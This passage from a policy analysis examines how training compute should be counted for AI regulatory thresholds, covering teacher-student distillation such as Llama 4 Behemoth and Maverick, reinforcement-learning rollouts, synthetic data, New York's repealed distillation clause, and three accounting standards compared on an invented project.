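Behemoth's total is less certain. Meta said its "overall data mixture" contained more than 30 trillion tokens but did not specify how many Behemoth would be trained on, and Behemoth was still training when Maverick came out. Lockwood, in *llama 4*, a page of personal notes, writes that Meta abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly. Its final total may therefore be lower than 5.2 × 10^25, or may never have been fixed.

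Even so, Behemoth's training almost certainly passed 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained Maverick by codistillation, in which the teacher and student are trained at the same time. Behemoth's training already required a forward pass over each piece of text, and Meta reused the resulting probabilities as soft targets for Maverick. Meta says it did this for most of Maverick's training data. If "most" means at least 11 of the 22 trillion tokens, Behemoth's training on them took at least 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeated text in Maverick's data would lower that figure, but training Behemoth on 5.8 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the threshold.

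### Three ways to count a student

A rule could count only the student's training, add the computation that produced the teacher's outputs, or add the teacher's whole training. Meta got most of the outputs for Maverick as a by-product of training Behemoth, so the second option could count all the computation that produced them or only the part done just for Maverick. A forward pass takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, so Behemoth's passes over all 22 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Less than half of those were just for Maverick.

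| What counts | Maverick's total, in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 2.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Student, plus teacher outputs made only for it | Between 2.2 and 8.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Student, plus all the teacher outputs it used | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Student, plus the teacher's training | At least 5.4 × 10^25, if Behemoth saw 30 trillion tokens | Yes |

Counting only the extra passes makes sense if the total is meant to measure the computation Meta did for Maverick, since Behemoth would have made the shared passes anyway. But a developer could then lower a student's total by training it at the same time as its teacher. If Meta had trained Behemoth first and then run it over the same text for Maverick, all of those passes would have been extra and the total would have been 1.5 × 10^25, even though the student might have been the same.

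The European Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train a teacher model, and the shared passes are part of that training. Maverick's total under the guidelines is therefore probably below 10^25 FLOP, even if the extra passes count.

An outsider would have trouble seeing the teacher's share of the compute. Meta reports that the chips training Behemoth, the teacher, averaged 390 trillion FLOP/s each. At that speed, running Behemoth over Maverick's training data would take about 9 million H100-hours, nearly four times the hours Meta reported for Maverick. The reported hours therefore leave out most or all of the teacher's work, and a cloud company that saw only Maverick's training job would count only the student's compute.

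### The case for adding the teacher's training, and its problems

Epoch AI points out that the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn, yet most rules ignore it. A developer could use most of its compute to train a teacher and release only students below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes closing this gap by counting the compute used to train the teacher as part of the student's development.

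Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned from an R1-series model late in its training. They object that DeepSeek's reported cost of less than $6 million left out the teacher. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3's own base model, so adding the teacher's full total would count V3's pre-training twice. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early version of R1, took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If the reinforcement learning for V3's teacher took about the same amount, adding the teacher's full total to V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP gives 7.3 × 10^24, while counting every operation once gives 4.0 × 10^24. A rule can forbid double counting, but the developer then has to know the teacher's full training history, including any models the teacher learned from.

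Double counting also arises when a teacher has several students. Meta also used Behemoth to teach Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model that took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so Behemoth's 5.2 × 10^25 would count toward both Scout's and Maverick's totals. That may be acceptable, because the threshold applies to each model separately and both models benefited from all of Behemoth's training. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse. If Behemoth had seven students, Maverick's total would fall to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold, even though Maverick would be no less capable.

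The more serious problem is that the teacher's compute far exceeds the student's. A model with a billion parameters that learned from Behemoth over a trillion tokens would use 6 × 10^21 FLOP for its own training, but its total, including Behemoth's, would be 5.2 × 10^25. It would be small enough to run on a phone, yet its total would exceed that of Llama 3.1 405B, and the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk.

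Developers often don't know an outside teacher's training compute, because its owner keeps the figure secret. Casper and colleagues would let them use reasonable estimates, based partly on the market price of compute. This works fairly well for the compute used to run the teacher. A developer that paid $1 million for a teacher's answers can't have used much more than 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices, unless the teacher's owner sold them at a loss. The price of the answers is a much weaker guide to how much compute the owner used to train the teacher.

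Casper and colleagues would leave out of the count any open model that a developer gets free from someone else, because its compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can use it. If Meta distilled Llama 3.1 405B into a student model, it would add the teacher's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to the student's total, but another company that downloaded the same teacher and trained an identical student would add nothing.

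### Covering students without adding up the compute

Before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos proposed two remedies that avoid adding the teacher's operations to the student's. A law could cover a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own total, or it could apply a lower threshold to models made by reuse. Based on their tenfold saving, they suggest lower thresholds of 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

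Either remedy would cover Maverick in the EU, but the lower threshold depends on the size of the saving. With a factor of 2.5 instead of ten, the threshold would be 4 × 10^24, and Maverick would be below it. A fixed discount also treats a model that learned from a teacher throughout training the same as one that was trained on a few thousand of the teacher's answers.

A rule that covered every student of a large teacher would avoid that calculation. It would also deal with what Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that the developer never releases. The regulator would still have to find out that the teacher exists, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that this depends on how thoroughly the regulator checks unreleased models. The rule's weakness is that there may be many students, so it could reach many small developers. They note that a team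 of six developed Orca.

### New York's distillation clause

New York adopted a version of this approach and then repealed it. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the student's own compute cost was above $5 million. The act's text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, which covered both soft targets and text generated by the teacher.

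Under this design, nobody had to divide the teacher's operations among its students or count them twice. A developer needed to know only whether the teacher's compute was above the threshold. The $5 million minimum, which an earlier version on the New York State Senate's website lacked, excluded small student models. The duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, so a small company that distilled someone else's model would usually have had no duties.

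The wording had its own gaps. A developer could have argued that its student was noticeably weaker than the teacher and so lacked "similar or equivalent capabilities". Using a teacher only to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning probably fell outside the definition, because reinforcement learning is not supervised learning.

The clause would not have covered Maverick, because Behemoth's estimated total is below 10^26. If Behemoth had been larger, Maverick's coverage could have depended on the price of compute. At $1.80 per H100-hour, Maverick's reported training time cost about $4.3 million, which is under the clause's minimum, but any price above $2.10 would have put it over.

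The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole article, including the distillation clause, and replaced it with one that doesn't mention distillation. According to Pozza, Scott and White, Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The original act was due to take effect 90 days after its signature on 19 December, so the clause appears to have been in force for about a week before the amendment moved the start to January 2027. The codified version, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), also has only the 10^26 definition. A summary in the National Law Review still lists distilled models as covered, but it dates from before the amendment.

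Hochul did not single out distillation when she explained the changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The replacement follows California's law, which had no distillation clause.

New York's current definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. A student trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher, so the teacher's training doesn't count toward the student's total. A developer that trains a teacher with more than 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer, even if it keeps the teacher private. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also send the state regular summaries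 of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the model internally. But if it releases only a student trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for that student.

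## AlphaGo Zero and reasoning models: compute spent generating training data

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games by playing against itself and training on the results. Before each move, its neural network suggested candidates and a search explored how the game might continue after each one. The search usually found a better move than the network's first guess, so DeepMind trained the network to predict the search's choice, which made later searches stronger.

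In a case study of AlphaGo Zero for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues put the search at 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move and training on that move at 10^11 FLOP. They call this a difference of two orders of magnitude, but the ratio is 540 to 1. The ratio is high because the search runs the network many times. Training on a position takes about three times the compute of a forward pass, so one pass took about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP and the search made roughly 1,600 passes per move.

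At those rates, playing ten million games of 200 moves would take 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but training on them once would take only 2 × 10^20. A rule that counted only parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used for play, because the positions depend on the network's current state and would be much less useful for training a different network.

### Rollouts, scoring and discarded attempts

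Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own training data. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers have to keep generating new attempts because the model changes with every update.

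For a model with N active parameters, writing a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. Scoring an attempt takes almost no compute if a program can compare the answer with a known one. Otherwise a reward model, a separate network trained to rate answers, has to read each attempt. A reward model as large as the trained model performs as many operations to read an attempt as the trained model did to write it, even though *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the time this takes negligible and *RLBoost* (2025) calls the overhead insignificant. The reward model finishes sooner because it can process all the tokens at once. Many developers also run a frozen copy of the starting model over the attempts, to keep the new version from drifting too far from it.

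Some attempts never reach the training step. In GRPO, a common method, the model learns by comparing the scores of different attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Developers generate large batches to find enough successes, and *DARTS* (2026) describes a method that allows for surplus attempts on each problem.

The table gives operations per token of training text, assuming that the reward model and the frozen copy are as large as the model being trained.

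| Step | Every attempt used | One attempt in four used |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the attempts | 2N | 8N |
| Scoring them | 2N | 8N |
| Running the frozen copy | 2N | 2N |
| Updating the parameters | 6N | 6N |
| Total | 12N | 24N |

Parameter updates are therefore half of the operations in one case and a quarter in the other. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for updates during reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If the developer trains on one attempt in four, generating the attempts adds another 4 × 10^24. This brings the total to 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold, even before counting the operations used to score the attempts.

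### Why chip time exaggerates the cost of rollouts

Most published figures for rollouts are shares of time rather than operations. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that rollouts took at least half of the training time for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that rollouts use up to 70% of computing resources when attempts run up to 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured their share of time at 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

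These shares are much higher than the quarter of operations that go to writing attempts when the developer uses every attempt and scoring takes no compute. To write each token, a chip must load the model's parameters from memory, and it sits idle for much of the time while they load. Chips that finish their attempts early also sit idle until the longest attempts are done.

This can badly mislead someone who estimates compute from hardware. Given the coding model's 84% figure, if the model trained once on every token it wrote and utilization was 40% during the updates, average utilization over the whole period would be about 8.5%. An outsider who applied 40% to all the chip-hours would overestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning almost fivefold.

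### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. The few figures available since then suggest that its share has fallen, at least for some models.

| Model | Compute after pre-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 1% of pre-training, for supervised fine-tuning | Estimate by Erben and colleagues |
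| o1 (2024) | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 20% of the total | Estimate cited by Erben and colleagues |
| Composer 2 (2026) | About three-quarters of the total | Cursor's statement; includes continued pre-training |

Composer 2 is the most recent example but probably not typical, because Cursor started from another company's finished model. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of a leading reasoning model that had shared details of how it divided its compute.

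Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. The faster rate, equivalent to 250- to 10,000-fold a year, could not have lasted long, because developers can sustain it only while reinforcement learning uses a small share of their compute. But at that rate, a developer's reinforcement learning compute would grow from 10% of its pre-training compute to an equal amount in under half a year.

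### GPT-4o and o3: similar loss, different capability

OpenAI's own measurements show how much a model can improve after pre-training. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, meaning their error in predicting unseen text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample from OpenAI's codebase.

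Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the losses beside scores on a capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
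|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. On a similar index that Epoch AI maintains, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 22 points is more than a year and a half of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

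Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning to the total would not fully solve this problem. If OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, as Epoch AI supposes, the extra training raised total compute by less than 10% and the score by 15.5 points. Some of the gain in score comes from o1 reasoning for longer before it answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pre-training and the move to reasoning models. But pre-training still matters. Cotra and colleagues find that the company's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

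### Synthetic data for pre-training

Developers also use models to generate text for pre-training. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 is an extreme case. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training.

If Phi-4 trained on 10 trillion tokens, the short formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and a quarter of that is 2.1 × 10^23. How many tokens that paid for depends on GPT-4o's size, which OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4o has 200 billion active parameters, that compute would produce about 525 billion tokens:

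(2.1 × 10^23) ÷ (2 × 2 × 10^11) = 5.25 × 10^11 tokens

With 50 billion active parameters, it would produce four times as many. A developer in Microsoft's position knows how many tokens it received but not how much compute each one took. It also has to count the tokens in its prompts. If the generator rewrites web pages at about their original length, processing the originals takes roughly as many operations as generating the new versions.

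Models also help select and prepare data. A classifier with a billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens to pick out the best pages performs 10^23 operations, which equals the EU's lowest threshold. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot used models to create whole practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. Whether "synthetic data generation" covers all of these uses is very much open to interpretation.

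### Rejected samples, shared data and user conversations

Rejected samples are easiest to count when the developer generated them itself. It can record every token its generator reads and writes, then multiply the total by the compute used per token. Erben and colleagues object that the compute behind one training example varies with how strict the filter is, since a developer might keep one answer in ten or one in a hundred, but this method doesn't need a figure for each example. The European Commission's approach of counting all the samples is therefore workable for data made in-house.

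If a developer uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a dataset and trains five models on it, the full amount belongs in each model's total, as it does when one teacher model has several students, because each model learned from all of the data. Adding up the five totals would then overstate the developer's overall compute.

Developers often get outside data with no record of how it was made. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute is secret. Under the EU's rules, a developer that downloads such a collection adds nothing to its compute count, while one that buys similar data privately has to estimate the compute used to make it. That estimate could easily be off several-fold, though for a small dataset the error would hardly affect the total.

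If a company trains a new model on its old model's conversations with users, the old model has already used compute to write its side of each conversation. OpenAI trained o3 partly on information that its users provide or generate, according to the model's system card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. A chatbot with 100 billion active parameters that writes a trillion tokens a day uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and would reach 10^25 FLOP in 50 days.

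If the company searches all of those chats for the best ones, the rule for rejected samples would seem to require counting the compute used for every chat. That would be hard to defend, because the company would have answered its users anyway. Counting only compute used specifically to make training data avoids this problem. But it also lets a company with many users collect valuable data without adding to its total, while a smaller competitor has to count the compute it uses to generate the same kind of data.

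### Whether to count data generation

In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI raises three issues with current measures. First, some compute improves a model far more than the same amount used elsewhere. DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on the 2024 AIME mathematics test using a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. Second, developers use compute outside the usual sum of pre-training and post-training, such as for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The revoked US executive order did not count such compute. Third, a finished model's abilities depend on the tools and computing time it gets in use.

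Epoch AI's database counts the compute used for pre-training and post-training but not for generating synthetic data, so its totals can be lower than those a developer would have to report in the EU.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* disputes that reinforcement learning improves models so much for the compute it uses. A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to 10,000 tokens, whereas pre-training gets a correction from every token. The two views are compatible, since reinforcement learning can teach a model very little per operation and still draw out a great deal of ability that the model acquired in pre-training.

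The main argument for leaving data generation out of the count is that the extra operations are a poor indicator of the finished model's capability. The data can also be used to train other models, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to work out how much of an outside model's compute turns into capability in the new one. An inefficient developer that generates a hundred answers to get one good one would have a higher total than a competitor that needed only ten, even if their models were equally capable.

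These arguments are much weaker for rollouts, because the developer runs the model itself, knows its size and can log every token. A count without rollouts would also omit a growing part of the compute used to train reasoning models. Erben and colleagues would include them because, like AlphaGo Zero's positions, they depend on the model's current state.

That distinction may be hard to defend, though, because a developer could argue that its rollouts are reusable data too. Developers usually discard rollouts after each round of updates, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats them as a record of what the model learned, and DeepSeek used samples prepared with R1 to improve six other models. A simpler rule would count everything a developer generates for a training run, whether or not another model could use it.

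### Compute used to answer questions

A finished model can get better results by using more compute to reason for longer or to choose among many answers. This compute is not training, because it does not change the model's parameters. The same kind of compute is part of training when a model learns from the output. For example, AlphaGo Zero's search is part of training when the network learns from the chosen move, but not during a match against a human.

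In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) sees this kind of reasoning as a challenge to laws based on the assumption that progress comes from larger pre-training runs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than the most economical level usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with 10^26. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

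They recommend that regulators account for this compute when calculating thresholds. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of a threshold aimed at developers, because the decision to use it comes later. Including it is difficult in practice because there is no single amount to add. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write one 1,000-token answer and 2 × 10^17 to write a thousand of them. A company that runs its own model can at least state the most compute it allows per question and test the model at that setting, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone with enough chips can exceed that limit.

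## Three accounting standards applied to one project

To calculate a model's total training compute, a developer needs rules for counting parameter updates, rollouts, synthetic data, teacher models and abandoned runs. In 2025, Casper and colleagues found only two published sets of rules, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, and one in the European Commission's consultation draft. They proposed a third. The three standards can give totals for the same project that differ by more than a factor of four and fall on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

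### An invented project

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Three trillion of these are synthetic tokens that the company generated with its own older model, which has 200 billion active parameters and took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company has published neither the older model nor the synthetic text. After pre-training, the new model generates 2 trillion tokens of rollouts for reinforcement learning, and the company trains it on the best quarter of them. A simple program checks the answers, so scoring takes almost no compute.

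The project is invented, but its proportions are plausible. The formulas from earlier sections give:

- Pre-training: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP
- Reinforcement learning updates: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP
- Writing the rollouts: 2 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^23 FLOP
- Generating the synthetic text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

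### What each standard includes

*Measuring Training Compute*, a 2024 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, has the narrowest rules. The Forum would count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and leave out recomputed activations and discarded versions of a model. It would add up the compute of separately trained parts only if the developer then trains them together, so a chat model and a separate safety filter would have separate totals. Developers could ignore small operations as long as their shortcuts change the total by less than 5%. If several variants of one base model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best one in each period of, say, six months, because assessing every variant would be expensive and add little information.

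The brief doesn't mention rollouts, synthetic data or teacher models. Pre-training and the reinforcement learning updates clearly count, and they total 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It is unclear whether rollouts count, because the model generates them during training but generating them doesn't change its parameters. Including them raises the total to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The company never trained the synthetic data generator jointly with the new model, so under the Forum's rule the generator's compute is probably counted separately, and generating the text would add nothing to the new model's total.

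Casper and colleagues propose seven principles:

1. Count all the compute and money the developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out the cost of open resources that the developer gets for free.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where developers can't get exact figures.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set independent thresholds for cost and for compute.
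7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months.

Their main aim is to stop developers from understating a model's training compute by counting only the last training run. Under the first principle, all five items count, including the generator's training, and the total is 4.1 × 10^25.

The European Commission's standard falls between the other two. Its general rule covers the rollouts, and it explicitly counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so the total is 1.09 × 10^25. It probably excludes the compute used to train the generator. The exclusion for training teacher and reward models does not name models that write pre-training text, but the Commission asks only for the forward passes that produced the data. Casper and colleagues had read the consultation draft as counting teacher models. If the Commission had kept such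 a rule, its total could also have been 4.1 × 10^25.

| Item | FLOP | Forum | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 3 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing rollouts | 4 × 10^23 | Unclear | Yes, under the general rule | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text | 1.2 × 10^24 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Training the generator | 3 × 10^25 | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
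| **Total** | | **9.3 or 9.7 × 10^24** | **1.09 × 10^25** | **4.1 × 10^25** |
| **Above 10^25?** | | **No** | **Yes** | **Yes** |

Erben and colleagues' framework for the Joint Research Centre builds on the Forum's brief, which they call a useful baseline that needs additions to cover "cumulative" compute. They would add the rollouts but not the synthetic text, for a total of 9.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

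### How the totals change with the project

The totals also depend on facts that have little to do with how capable the model is. Each row below changes one thing about the project.

| Change | Forum | Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 or 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.09 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| The generator is another company's open model | Same | Same | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| The company published the synthetic text a year before the project | Same | 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably 9.7 × 10^24 |
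| The company recomputes all activations for the new model | Same | Same | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| The company runs reinforcement learning four times and keeps the best result | Same | 1.09 or 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

In the second row, Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources removes three-quarters of the total, although the new model could be identical.

They noticed that a developer could exploit the exemption by publishing parts of its own project, so they suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released within, for example, six months before the project began. If the company had published its synthetic text three months before the project, its total would remain 4.1 × 10^25. A company could still avoid the count by publishing earlier. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such waiting period.

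### The Forum's exclusions and the replies

Casper and colleagues argue that the Forum's exclusions would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. This argument is more convincing for some exclusions than for others.

The Forum leaves out recomputed activations because recomputing them saves memory but doesn't make the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would count every operation the hardware carries out, even multiplications by zero. The Forum has the better argument here, because recomputing an activation gives the same number again, so a developer can't use the exclusion to build a stronger model in secret. In this project, recomputing everything would add 3.1 × 10^24 operations, enough to raise a total of 9.7 × 10^24 well above the threshold.

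The case for excluding discarded branches is weaker. The Forum argues that information from these branches is not explicitly part of the final model. That describes a small trial run fairly well, but it is less convincing if the company runs the whole reinforcement learning stage four times and releases the best result. The three rejected versions would take 2.1 × 10^24 operations, and choosing among four finished candidates can improve the released model just as choosing the best of four rollouts can. The Commission excludes experiments that help only through "lessons learnt by humans". It doesn't say whether picking the best of several finished versions is such a lesson, so the last row of the table has two possible totals for the EU.

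Erben and colleagues agree with the Forum because they think experiments contribute to the field's general progress. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that research is a gray area, since no company can completely separate the work behind one model from its other research. A rule could count full-length candidates for release and leave out smaller trials, but regulators would then have to define "full-length".

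The largest disagreement is about separately trained models. The Forum's rule excludes the compute used to train the generator and to generate its text, about 76% of the broad total. Casper and colleagues call this the "distillation loophole". The gap is real, though counting a teacher's entire training also causes problems, as the Llama 4 case showed.

In the EU, the company might have duties for the generator itself, since training it took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission treats a model used only internally as placed on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others. Generating training data for a commercial model could arguably be such a process. If so, the company would have to notify the Commission about the generator despite never releasing it, and leaving the generator's training compute out of the new model's total would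 matter less.

Casper and colleagues also object to letting developers choose the calculation method according to context. The Forum prefers the architecture-based count for precision but accepts a hardware-based count for a first screening. Its brief describes the hardware-based count as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, and doesn't mention utilization. If pre-training ran at 40% utilization, that formula would give 2.25 × 10^25 for a stage that took 9 × 10^24. This upper bound is good enough for screening but would be a poor final figure.

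### Safety work and cost

The third principle excludes compute used for activities such as filtering child sexual abuse material out of the training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests and testing it for national security risks. Casper and colleagues don't want developers to skip this work to keep their total down. The European Commission also excludes purely diagnostic testing, but it counts the compute used to train a model to refuse requests, because that training updates the model's parameters.

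Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that improves capability, and safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. Data filtering raises the same difficulty. Running a 10-billion-parameter classifier over all 15 trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^23 operations. The seven principles would exempt these operations if the classifier looked only for illegal material, but not if it also picked out well-written pages. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in a report that auditors can check.

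If a tenth of the reinforcement learning updates taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, they would account for 3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.3% of the Commission's total. Few developers seem likely to skip this training to reduce their count by 0.3%, unless they are extremely close to the threshold.

A developer can also lower its compute count by buying human-written text instead of generating synthetic text, which a separate cost threshold would address. Synthetic text takes a lot of compute to generate but costs little. At Heim and Koessler's chip price, this project's synthetic text cost about $840,000. Human-written text might cost the company far more, but buying it would add no compute, so the project's EU total would fall to 9.7 × 10^24. Casper and colleagues want the duties to apply when a model exceeds either threshold. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models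 that exceeded both its compute and cost thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the duties by staying below one of them.

### Newer standards

Standards bodies have not settled these questions. CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organizations, adopted special measures in October 2025 to finish delayed standards for the AI Act by the end of 2026, but their announcement does not mention a standard for counting training compute. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026), published in June, is meant to help developers train models more efficiently and compare training strategies. It does not set a rule for what counts toward a legal total.

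South Korea has gone further. Its AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, and the science ministry then published a guideline on AI safety, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also meet criteria on technology and impact. BKL's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) says the draft guideline covers which components count and when and how to measure them. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists the draft's three methods as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical estimation, and hardware logs. The guideline is not binding, and the ministry's formal notice on how to carry out the safety duties was still a draft in August, when BSA, a software industry group, used its *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」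 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026) to ask for a delay. The invented project would be below Korea's threshold even on the broadest of the three counts.

Carbon accountants also have to decide which model's total includes the emissions from training a teacher. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes counting the energy used to run the teacher in the student's total, and the teacher's training in the teacher's own total. The paper compares this to recycled aluminum, where manufacturers count the energy for reprocessing the metal but not the emissions of the original smelter. The proposal is close to the Commission's treatment of the generator.

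The analogy is less helpful for a compute threshold than for emissions. The paper presents its rule's reward for distillation as an advantage, because training a student takes less energy than training a comparable model from scratch. But Casper and colleagues want to remove that reward from thresholds meant to identify capable models.

### Records and prediction

A broad rule can be easier to apply than a narrow one. A company's cluster logs include every operation its chips performed, whether for updates, rollouts or failed runs. Under a narrow rule, the company has to work out which of these to subtract, and Erben and colleagues point out that a hardware-based count can't show what particular operations were used for. Under a broad rule, the company can keep more of the raw total, although if it trains several models on one cluster, it still has to divide the chip-hours among them.

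The main difficulty is counting work done on other companies' hardware. If the company had bought its synthetic text through another developer's online service, it might know that it received 3 trillion tokens but not how large the generator was. The rest of the project comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so the Commission's total would exceed the threshold if the generator had more than 50 billion active parameters. The company would have to guess whether it did. A cost threshold would avoid this guess, because the company would have an invoice for the text.

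EU providers already keep some of the necessary records. Their technical documentation must cover the computational resources used for training, and they must publish a summary of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) lists the summary template's questions on synthetic data, which cover whether the provider created such data and which models generated it, but not how many tokens each model generated. Reporting those token counts and each model's active parameters would be enough for a rough count of the compute used to generate the data.

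Casper and colleagues' itemized reports would go further, giving a description, a calculation and a total for each activity. Regulators could then agree on the items even if they disagreed about which ones to count. For the invented project, a regulator could calculate any of the totals from five items, and a developer would not need separate records for each law. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such reports create extra work and could expose sensitive information. In this project, the report would reveal the size of an unreleased model.

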